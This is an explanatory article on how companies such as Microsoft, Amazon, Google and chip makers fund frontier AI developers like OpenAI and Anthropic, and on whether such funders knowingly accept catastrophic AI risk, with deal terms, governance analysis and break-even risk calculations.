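# Corporate investment in frontier AI developers, and whether funders knowingly accept catastrophic risk

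## Who pays for frontier AI, and what "knowingly accepting" catastrophe would mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. They all depend on funders, meaning anyone who supplies them with capital. Funders include large technology companies, venture capital firms, government investment funds and, since 2026, members of the public with brokerage accounts.

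Several leaders of these developers have said publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, meaning harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The risk of a catastrophe that would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects is called existential risk. Funders have kept investing despite the warnings. Critics and defenders of the industry disagree about whether funders understood the warnings and went ahead anyway, and often about what it would mean to have done so.

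### Why developers need outside money

Training a frontier model means running many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. Serving the model, which means answering customers' requests, takes more chips and continues for as long as people use it. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic's cost of serving customers was $2.4 billion, while it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models, which had yet to earn anything.

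Chips also need buildings and electricity, which take years to put in place, so a developer has to reserve capacity long before it knows how much it will sell. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it depends on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute". Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that its compute contracts run from one to 20 years. By November 2026 the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, came to $900.9 billion and stretched to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gave the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion. At that pace, a full year's revenue would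 be about $67 billion, less than the amount due. Anthropic is counting on growth to close the gap, but many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, Kahn noted.

Investors' money can, however, secure future computing power for a developer while it is still in the bank. Mowshowitz counted $141 billion raised and $131 billion still in hand. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Other companies own the data centres and can finance them because Anthropic has promised to pay rent. Anthropic's cash makes that promise credible.

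Other developers have had fewer financial resources. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, had billions of dollars in debt and little revenue when his rocket company, SpaceX, took it over, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business in October 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that observers considered the changes critical to continuing to raise billions for models and data centres.

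### The main funders

Five pairings of a technology company with a developer matter most.

| Funder | Developer | Since | Form of ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 2019 | Minority stake, roughly 27% in October 2025 |
| Amazon | Anthropic | 2023 | Minority stake, 14.6% in November 2026, all non-voting; also holds loans that can turn into shares |
| Google | Anthropic | By early 2023 | Minority stake, 13.4% in November 2026, all non-voting |
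| Google | DeepMind, now Google DeepMind | 2014 | Whole ownership |
| SpaceX | xAI | February 2026 | Whole ownership |

Microsoft's percentage is OpenAI's own figure and counts all convertible securities as if they were already shares. The Anthropic percentages come from the company's final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (Tamsut, 2026) reported that the SpaceX deal joined two companies Musk already controlled.

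Google appears in the table twice, and Microsoft has bought shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, so the biggest funders back more than one developer. They are also strategic funders, meaning they sell developers computing power or chips, or resell their models. Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". A cloud company in that position earns rent and resale fees from a developer regardless of what its shares in that developer are worth.

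Anthropic's backers also include the chip maker Nvidia, venture firms such as Spark Capital and Menlo Ventures, and the sovereign wealth funds of Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi (Nolan, 2026, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*). The general public joined these investors in 2026, when SpaceX raised $75 billion in its June listing and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its November listing (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of the shares in its offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

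### What shareholders own and what they control

Equity is ownership of a company, divided into shares. A shareholder has a claim on whatever is left after the company pays its debts, and gains if the company pays out profits or the shares rise in price. Shares usually also carry votes, which shareholders use to elect the directors. The directors appoint the chief executive and make the largest decisions.

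Anthropic has thoroughly separated financial ownership from voting power. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), shares for the public carry one vote each, while shares for its strategic partners have the same claim on the company's value but no vote except where the law requires one. Two other classes have no claim on profits. One lets a body of trustees elect a majority of the directors, and the other gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon, which owns 14.6% of Anthropic, therefore has a great deal of money at stake but almost no say through its shares.

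Directors owe their company a duty to inform themselves before making decisions and to put its interests ahead of their own. In an ordinary American corporation, that mostly means working for the shareholders' financial benefit within the law. Courts rarely second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest, so directors have wide discretion. The law does not require Amazon's board to invest in an AI developer, and the board could decline on safety grounds if directors judged that to be in the company's long-term interest. An executive who says that duty to shareholders left no choice but to invest is therefore overstating what the law requires.

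Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit company are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company materially affects. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The balancing duty binds the developers' directors, not the funders'. Under Delaware law, which governs both companies, only shareholders can sue to enforce it, so people without shares have no claim under it even if the company's conduct harms them. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

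Limited liability means shareholders can lose no more than they invested. Suppose a fund invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer's model causes $1 trillion of damage. The injured can sue the developer and may take everything it owns. The fund loses its $10 billion, and the injured bear any losses the developer cannot cover. The same rule generally protects a parent company that owns all of a separately incorporated subsidiary. Courts make exceptions, mainly when an owner has abused the company's separate status or has itself committed the wrong.

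### Two meanings of "risk"

In finance, "risk" usually means the chance that an investment loses money. In debates about AI safety, it usually means the chance that AI harms people, most of whom are not investors. The two are easy to confuse because both can be called "existential". On 26 October 2026, the day Anthropic published its prospectus (the document a company must give investors before selling shares to the public), Forlini called computing power "existential to Anthropic's business". The same day, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted the company's warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A shortage of chips could end Anthropic, but it would not threaten humanity.

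Financial losses for investors and catastrophic harm to the public can occur separately. If Anthropic's customers left while its computing bills stayed fixed, shareholders could lose their entire investment without anyone dying. Or a model could help someone start an epidemic while the developer's revenue kept rising, at least until investigators traced the epidemic to the model.

Some events would harm both shareholders and the public, and those cause the most confusion. Anthropic told investors that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover. Shareholders would then face the risk that the company could go bankrupt, and victims might go uncompensated. Companies write a prospectus for potential investors, so they include dangers to the public mainly as dangers to the company.

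Evidence that a funder weighed "the risks" therefore means little unless we know which risks. When Anthropic's shares swung widely on their first day of trading, a commentator quoted by CBS News attributed the swings to "wildly different opinions" about how profitable the company would be. Investors who disagree about profitability may not have considered catastrophe at all.

### Four tests of knowing acceptance

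The accusation against funders rests on two undisputed facts: leading developers have issued warnings (Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%), and investors have kept buying. But a funder may have dismissed the warnings as publicity, or believed them and concluded that funding a careful developer reduces the danger. In the strict sense, a funder knowingly accepts a catastrophic risk if it heard of the risk, believed it was real and invested anyway. That gives two tests, disclosure and belief. Two more, terms and consent, concern what the funder did about the risk and whether the risk was the funder's to accept.

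Disclosure concerns whether anyone told the funder about the risk. Anthropic told buyers in its November 2026 share offering in writing, and admitted that the concern exists "within our organization". Nolan thought the filing held perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public. Mowshowitz complained that it mentions existential risk only briefly and that Anthropic plays the danger down "quite a lot". Both can be right, because the language is startling for a prospectus but mild beside a chief executive's estimate of one chance in ten or worse. The filing dates from October 2026, so it is not evidence of what Microsoft knew in 2019 or Amazon in 2023. It is relevant to what Google, Microsoft and Nvidia knew that November, when, as Lichtenberg reported, they bought Anthropic shares in a private sale at the offering price.

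Belief is harder to establish because contracts don't show it. The evidence has to come from what the decision-makers wrote, did and said under oath. Belief also comes in degrees. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% may honestly call it unlikely, yet would be unlikely to board an aircraft with the same chance of crashing. And a funder is usually an organisation, so one has to ask whose belief counts. Tesla surprised its shareholders in January 2026 by revealing that it had invested $2 billion in xAI, according to Fortune (2026). Those shareholders became indirect funders of a frontier developer through a decision that Tesla's management had already made, and their own beliefs about AI played no direct part in it.

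A funder that took catastrophe seriously might have shown it by negotiating a lower price or by attaching conditions to the deal. A lower price compensates the funder for bearing the risk but does not reduce anyone else's exposure. A condition, such as a right to see safety test results or to withhold money if the developer drops a safeguard, could make the harm less likely. A deal with neither does not prove that the funder was indifferent. A shareholder without votes has little leverage, and one who asks for more influence may attract competition regulators. The US Federal Trade Commission, for example, opened an inquiry into the cloud companies' AI stakes under its former chair, Lina Khan.

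The question of consent is whether a funder had any right to accept the risk for people whom nobody consulted. Directors may risk their shareholders' money because the shareholders handed it over for that purpose. People outside the company have given directors no such authority, and a board that weighs their interests, as a public benefit corporation's must, has still not asked them. A standard of universal consent, however, would also forbid aviation and the chemical industry. Societies let those industries impose some danger on bystanders, on the understanding that public authorities set limits and companies pay for the damage they do. But payment is not an adequate safeguard if, as Anthropic itself warned, the harm could exceed what all insurers together could cover, and after an extinction there would be nobody to pay. For risks of that size, the argument for consent has to rest almost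 entirely on limits that a public authority set beforehand.

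## How the investments are built: cash, computing contracts, licences and non-voting shares

Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in an AI developer, and the developer promises to spend $4 billion on that company's servers over the next few years. The investment comes back to the cloud company as revenue. Only part of that revenue is profit, because the company must pay for chips and electricity, but it also gains a large customer and a stake in the developer. A US Federal Trade Commission staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), calls this "circular spending" in its study of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic.

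The FTC used its power to compel companies to hand over internal documents for this study. In one document, a cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud contract first among its strategic reasons for a partnership. One cloud company also thought its potential losses were limited, because it could resell the servers or use them itself if the developer ran out of money. At least one company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but FTC staff thought documents from several companies suggested that those companies saw the two as linked. The amount invested could be close to the amount the developer agreed to spend. According to press reports the staff collected, Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google.

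Most of the deals combine several exchanges. A funder may supply cash, loans, chips or discounted computing, often in instalments that depend on the developer reaching a target or the funder delivering equipment. In return, the funder may get shares, a licence to use the developer's technology, a percentage of the developer's revenue, a fee for reselling the developer's models, or a guaranteed minimum of purchases.

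### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, a further sum in March 2021, and $10 billion in January 2023, according to *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA). The CMA withheld the 2021 figure as commercially confidential but gave the total as $13 billion, which leaves $2 billion for 2021. Microsoft invested again in October 2024, and a press report cited by staff at the US Federal Trade Commission put the amount at about $750 million.

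Under the 2023 contracts, Microsoft had a claim on OpenAI's profits up to a cap. It also had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology, except for some that OpenAI kept, including any artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most work. Microsoft used OpenAI's models in the Copilot assistants for its search engine, office software and Windows. Microsoft had to build a series of supercomputers, and OpenAI had to buy dedicated capacity on them and use Microsoft as its only cloud supplier. Each company also paid the other a share of its revenue from the technology.

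The licence protected Microsoft in case OpenAI collapsed. Shares in a failed company are usually worth little, but Microsoft would still have had the technology. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". OpenAI's board had fired its own chief executive, Sam Altman, days earlier.

The two companies have since loosened the arrangement in stages.

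| Term | January 2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud supply | Microsoft is OpenAI's only supplier | OpenAI can buy computing elsewhere, but software developers can reach its models only through Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft is the primary supplier, and OpenAI can sell all its products through any cloud |
| Licence to OpenAI's technology | Exclusive, except for AGI and some other technology | Exclusive until AGI; covers models and products until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |
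| Revenue share | Each company pays the other | Continues until an expert panel verifies AGI | Only OpenAI pays, until 2030 and up to a fixed total |

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% in the new company at about $135 billion, around ten times what it had paid in. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity. OpenAI in turn agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, which was about 18 times Microsoft's whole investment. The new licence also covered models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", which Microsoft did not define in its announcement.

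The April 2026 terms ended Microsoft's exclusivity. Microsoft (2026) explained that OpenAI's products still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support the features they need and chooses not to, but that OpenAI can now sell them through any cloud company. Foley (2026) pointed out in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses by then. OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, 20% according to the news story *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The payments no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so reaching AGI would not end them. They are capped, but the companies have not published the cap.

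OpenAI's accounts for 2025, reported by the journalist Ed Zitron and verified by the *Financial Times*, give an idea of how much money flows back to investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a Cape Fear Advisors newsletter series based on company filings, noted that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion in costs went to Microsoft. That was about $17 billion, more than Microsoft had invested since 2019 and more than OpenAI's entire revenue of $13.1 billion. Microsoft and the Japanese investment group SoftBank, another of OpenAI's funders, were also customers and together provided about 9% of that revenue.

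A company with costs this high needs more than one large funder. OpenAI completed a $122 billion financing round in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank among the funders, according to heise's *Anthropic becomes the world's most valuable AI startup*. The round was about nine times as large as all of Microsoft's investments in OpenAI up to October 2024. Amazon and Nvidia, like Microsoft, have now funded both OpenAI and Anthropic.

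### Amazon and Google in Anthropic

Amazon first invested in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares on agreed terms. It put in $8 billion this way between 2023 and 2025. Lenders have a claim on whatever is left of a failed developer before its shareholders do, and those with convertible notes can still take shares at the price agreed earlier if the developer prospers.

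Some of Amazon's loans to Anthropic had already become shares by the time Anthropic listed in November 2026, but $6.2 billion in convertible notes remained. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in the November instalment of *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, found from the final prospectus that these notes convert into 1.84 billion shares, at an average of about $3.37 each. The conversion price is about $2.09 or $5.05, depending on when Amazon lent the money, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). The public paid $83 a share, which made the shares Amazon could get for its $6.2 billion worth $152.8 billion, nearly 25 times as much.

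Amazon could not convert all of the notes at once, because its contract does not let conversion take its ownership above 12%. Notes for about 293 million shares converted at the listing. The rest, which cover 1.55 billion shares, can convert at the end of any quarter when there is room under the limit. Anthropic must repay in cash any notes that have not converted by the time they fall due.

Together with shares from its other investments, the conversion gave Amazon 14.6% of Anthropic's outstanding shares. This is above the 12% limit, which presumably applies to a wider count that includes shares Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Amazon chose not to waive the limit. Full conversion would have given it 23.6%, so the 14.6% figure leaves out much of its financial interest.

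Amazon also invested $5 billion in Anthropic in April 2026 and may add up to $20 billion over time. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026), the deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion, although Anthropic had raised money at $380 billion in February and had since drawn offers at more than $800 billion. Amazon paid less than half the price other investors were apparently willing to pay. It has also agreed to lend Anthropic more in steps as it delivers computing capacity, so Anthropic can borrow more as its bills from Amazon grow.

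In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, with $10 billion paid immediately and $30 billion depending on milestones (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the milestones include revenue targets, but that Anthropic blacked out the figures when it published the contracts. Anthropic also blacked out the amounts of capacity that trigger Amazon's loans.

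Shortly before Anthropic's listing, Google still had $20 billion of conditional funding on offer. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Google spent half of that on shares at the offering price. Anthropic got the cash without meeting the remaining conditions, but Google's total commitment did not grow. The purchase brought Google's stake to 13.4%, below a contractual ceiling of 14.99%.

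In return, Anthropic has promised Google at least about $121.3 billion of business from April 2026 to July 2033, and Amazon at least $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036. Both amounts are due "regardless of actual usage", according to the final prospectus, which Lichtenberg quoted. Together they come to about $231 billion, or $4.50 for every dollar that Amazon and Google have paid in.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn fees by reselling Anthropic's Claude models. A business that already rents servers from Amazon can buy Claude through the same account. The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 47% in 2025, and made up 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The fees Anthropic pays these resellers rose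 by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026.

At the $83 offering price, Lichtenberg calculated, Amazon and Google had made roughly $260 billion on paper:

| | Amazon | Google | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares held after the listing | 1.94 billion | 1.77 billion | 3.71 billion |
| Value at $83 a share | $161 billion | $147 billion | $308 billion |
| Paid in | $18 billion | $33 billion | $51 billion |
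| Paper gain | $143 billion | $114 billion | $257 billion |

The sum leaves out Amazon's unconverted notes, which would add about $128 billion, for a total of about $385 billion. The gains are on paper, and either company would probably push the price down if it tried to sell so many shares quickly. But they do affect the profits that funders report. Between January and September 2026, Amazon reported gains of $62.9 billion on its stakes in private companies, most of it from Anthropic. As Amazon's notes rose in value, Anthropic's liability for them grew, and Anthropic booked a non-cash charge of $94.3 billion over the same nine months (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding it Up*).

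### Chip makers as lenders and shareholders

Seven companies, most of them Anthropic's suppliers, bought $26 billion of its non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the public offering. Google and Nvidia bought $10 billion each, and the chip designer AMD bought $2.5 billion. Broadcom, Micron and Microsoft bought $1 billion each, and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC bought $500 million. Each paid $83 a share, about 25 times the average price in Amazon's notes. Amazon agreed to its terms when far fewer people expected Anthropic to be worth a trillion dollars.

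AMD's purchase was part of a July 2026 hardware deal, in which it agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. In effect, AMD gives a customer capital for using its products and gets shares in return. The $2.5 billion that AMD paid in November counts towards the total, so it will make the next payments only after Anthropic has passed the milestones for the first half.

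Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic for about $125.2 billion over five years. Anthropic can cover up to $42 billion of the rent by giving Broadcom notes, which are promises to pay later. Rijo found that the notes only cover this rent and never provide cash. They carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them while it is in breach of the agreement. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it as it falls due, so at 9%, $1 billion of postponed rent grows to about $1.09 billion after a year.

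Broadcom has also guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The FTC staff thought that circular spending could reduce a cloud company's potential losses, and a company that can reuse its servers has some protection. Broadcom's position looks riskier because, if Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose its rent, its loans and the value of its shares, and also have to pay under the guarantee. It would still have equipment to lease to someone else, but a crisis that bankrupted Anthropic might well reduce demand for AI chips too.

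### Influence without votes

Amazon and Google generally cannot vote their shares in Anthropic, but Anthropic told investors that the shares generally convert into ordinary voting stock if either company sells them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic's prospectus has sections on its main shareholders and its dealings with related parties, and the definitions for both depend on voting shares. Cape Fear Advisors noticed that those sections therefore leave out Amazon and Google, even though they are among Anthropic's largest owners and suppliers. Their contracts appear elsewhere in the document.

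When the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decides how much control a funder has over a company, it looks at supply contracts and financing as well as votes and board seats. British merger law recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect a company's commercial policy. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide that policy. The highest is a controlling interest, which usually comes with a majority of the votes.

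The CMA applied this test to Microsoft after OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. Microsoft had no seat on the board and no advance warning of the firing. It announced that it had hired Altman, then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. Most of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless Altman returned. The CMA wanted to know whether Microsoft's part in his return meant that it now controlled OpenAI.

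In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. It found that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy, but that OpenAI now relied on Microsoft less for computing. Microsoft agreed that it had been able to influence OpenAI materially since 2019 but denied ever gaining control, and cited OpenAI's partnership with Apple as a sign of OpenAI's independence. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither influence nor control, and that OpenAI alone decided which models to build and how to divide resources between research, safety work and products. In a later submission, it discussed Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs and gave examples of how Microsoft had used what the CMA called "potential levers". The CMA redacted the inputs and the examples, so outsiders cannot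 tell what Microsoft wanted or whether any of it concerned safety.

Even so, Microsoft's admission is good evidence that a funder can have substantial influence without being able to appoint a director. Microsoft did have the right to appoint one to OpenAI's charity under the 2019 and 2021 contracts, but never used it.

The CMA could not review the influence it had found. In 2019, when the AI sector was young and OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, it had not thought the first investment worth investigating. The time limit for doing so had since passed. Microsoft's later investments would have counted as a new merger only if they had given it more control over OpenAI. The CMA stressed that its decision did not clear the partnership of competition concerns. In 2024 it had also looked at Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic and taken neither case further.

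Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove called the Microsoft decision a sign that big technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang our competition regulator", according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. Microsoft replied that the partnership promotes competition and innovation.

A supplier's influence depends on how easily each side could do without the other. Anthropic warned investors that cloud companies might put their own computing needs first, or those of customers "including competitors in which they have invested". Anthropic has committed to spend an average of about $16.5 billion a year with Google, about 4% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Its yearly commitment to Amazon equals 1.5% of Amazon's revenue. Both companies could do without Anthropic's business, but Anthropic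 would struggle to replace that much computing at short notice. Its yearly commitment to Broadcom equals about 39% of Broadcom's revenue, so Broadcom could not easily threaten such a large customer.

A supplier can have this kind of influence without owning shares. SpaceX, which owns the rival developer xAI, rents computing to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month under a contract that runs to May 2029. Either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can protect itself by spreading its purchases across suppliers, which now include Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and several others.

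Paying in instalments can affect a developer's decisions even if the funder never makes a demand. For example, if Anthropic held back a new model for six months to fix a safety problem and so missed one of Google's revenue targets, it might be unable to draw some of the $10 billion that Google still has on offer. The known triggers in these contracts are revenue, computing capacity and chip installation, all of which reward growth. A funder worried about catastrophe could have made an instalment depend on a safety test instead, and the contracts are too heavily redacted to rule out that one did.

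The incentive is probably weaker than it was. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sales, so it could afford to miss a target. Zinner also cautions that just because suppliers have contractual rights does not mean any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

Cloud companies also gain influence by reselling developers' models. A cloud company that handles a large part of a developer's sales could make that developer's models harder to find or promote its own instead. Anthropic said its arrangements give cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and both Amazon and Google sell models that compete with Claude.

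The FTC staff found that at least one developer had to offer its models on its partner's cloud on equal terms with its own service, and could not release a new model on its own service first. Such a rule could prevent a developer from trying a powerful model on its own service for a few weeks as a precaution, where it can watch for misuse, before a cloud company sells it to thousands of businesses.

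The FTC staff also found that at least one cloud company had the right to consult with or advise its developer's leaders, and that at least one received advance notice of important decisions. Some cloud companies could see a developer's model specifications, development methods and revenue. In at least one partnership, employees of each company could work inside the other. A cloud company with engineers inside a developer could learn things about the developer's models that the public could not. However, the FTC staff were studying competition and did not ask whether anyone passed on warnings about catastrophic risk.

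The FTC staff wanted regulators to watch whether the partnerships would limit other developers' access to computing and skilled engineers, make it harder for developers to change suppliers, or give cloud companies sensitive information that their rivals lacked. The study did not find that any company had broken the law. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC at the time, said the partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships*. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, disagreed with part of the report. His *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) emphasised AI's promise for innovation and economic growth.

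Khan returned to the subject when Anthropic listed in November 2026, saying that the cloud companies' stakes created "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. Anthropic partly agreed, telling investors that the cloud companies' overlapping roles create conflicts of interest that are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

A funder could use this influence to make a developer more careful. When Microsoft gave up an observer's seat on the board of OpenAI's charity in July 2024, a company spokesperson said OpenAI would hold regular meetings with its partners, partly to strengthen collaboration on "safety and security". A cloud company could go further and refuse to supply computing for a model it considered dangerous. But it would be turning away a customer, and if the refusal slowed the developer down, the cloud company's shares in that developer would probably lose value.

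## What an investor loses in a catastrophe, and whether market prices show the risk

Because of limited liability, an investor in an AI developer loses the same amount whether the developer goes bankrupt or causes a catastrophe. An investor who cares only about money can therefore treat a catastrophe like any other business failure.

Suppose a funder invests a sum I. It gets back V if the developer succeeds commercially and nothing if the developer fails. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe that makes the investment worthless, and let q be the chance of commercial success if no catastrophe happens. On average the funder gets back (1 − p)qV, so investing pays when

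(1 − p)qV > I

Rearranging gives the break-even chance of catastrophe, above which the funder expects to lose money:

p = 1 − I/(qV)

### Microsoft's break-even point

A January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board projected a $92 billion return on a total investment of $13 billion in OpenAI, according to GeekWire. If success was certain barring a catastrophe (q = 1), the investment would break even on average when the chance of catastrophe was 1 − 13/92, or about 86%. If success was as likely as failure barring a catastrophe (q = ½), the break-even chance would be 1 − 13/46, or about 72%. If q was below about 14%, the investment would lose money on average even with no chance of catastrophe.

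GeekWire did not say whether the $92 billion includes the original $13 billion. If it does not, V is $105 billion and the thresholds rise slightly, to 88% and 75%. The timing of the payoff matters more. If the $92 billion came after ten years and Microsoft wanted a return of 10% a year, the payoff would have been worth about $35 billion in 2023, and the thresholds would fall to 63% and 27%.

The formula also leaves out payoffs between nothing and V, and the gain a funder keeps if it sells its shares before a catastrophe. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes the $92 billion as a target, and Microsoft may have thought a smaller return more likely.

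Microsoft's directors might not have accepted an 86% chance of catastrophe, but a much smaller chance would hardly have affected the deal's finances. At even odds of success, a 10% chance of catastrophe lowers the average payoff from $46 billion to $41.4 billion, still more than three times the stake. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. A company willing to accept that chance of getting nothing has little financial reason to turn down a deal because of a further 10% chance of catastrophe.

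### Counting everyone else

The investor's formula leaves out everyone but the investor. If AI succeeds, other people gain from cheaper services or better medicine. Call the value of those benefits B. If it causes a catastrophe, other people suffer harm, which we can call L. Counting both, the investment does more good than harm on average when

(1 − p)q(V + B) > I + pL

The break-even chance of catastrophe becomes

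p = [q(V + B) − I] / [q(V + B) + L]

Suppose, for illustration, that B is $10 trillion and L is $100 trillion, though nobody knows the true values. With Microsoft's figures and q = 1, the threshold falls from 86% to about 9%.

A harm of $100 trillion is small for a catastrophe. The Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so $100 trillion corresponds to ten million deaths. At the same value per life, the deaths of all eight billion people would come to $80,000 trillion. Using the lower values of governments in poorer countries would reduce that figure, and counting future generations would raise it.

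| What the sum includes | Break-even p if q = 1 | Break-even p if q = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake and payoff only | 86% | 72% |
| Also $10 trillion of benefits and $100 trillion of harm to others | 9% | 5% |
| Also $10 trillion of benefits and $80,000 trillion of harm to others | 0.013% | 0.006% |

With the middle row's values, investing is good for both Microsoft and the public if the chance of catastrophe is below 9%. Between 9% and 86%, Microsoft gains on average while the public loses. Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% falls inside that range. But the range depends heavily on B, the value of successful AI to other people. If B were $100 trillion, the public's threshold would rise from 9% to about 50%.

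Limited liability lets an investor ignore the harm a catastrophe would do to other people (L). That harm would affect the investor's decision only if someone charged for it, such as a court that held the funder itself responsible or an insurer that set a premium in advance. The investor also can't collect the benefits that AI brings to other people (B). Private investors may therefore underfund AI that is safe and useful, and overfund AI that is dangerous and profitable.

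### How much risk people would accept for faster growth

Putting a fixed dollar value on benefits ignores that money matters less to people as they get richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) accounts for this. In its model, AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year, compared with the roughly 2% that the United States has averaged for 150 years, but each year of using AI also carries a small chance of human extinction.

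In the model, society should keep using the AI until another year of growth is no longer worth the risk of extinction. That point comes when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly chance of extinction. With 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction, society should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is valued at about $250,000 and a year of consumption at about $40,000, so the ratio is about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying.

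How long society should run the AI depends on risk aversion, written γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption adds the same amount to their wellbeing whether they start poor or rich. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total chance of extinction is 4%. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, society should never start, for either value of γ. Jones chose the 1% and 2% as illustrations and called them "completely made up".

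A second version of the model does not require an estimate of the yearly risk. In it, society faces a single gamble, and the model calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for each kind of reward.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth, and death rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

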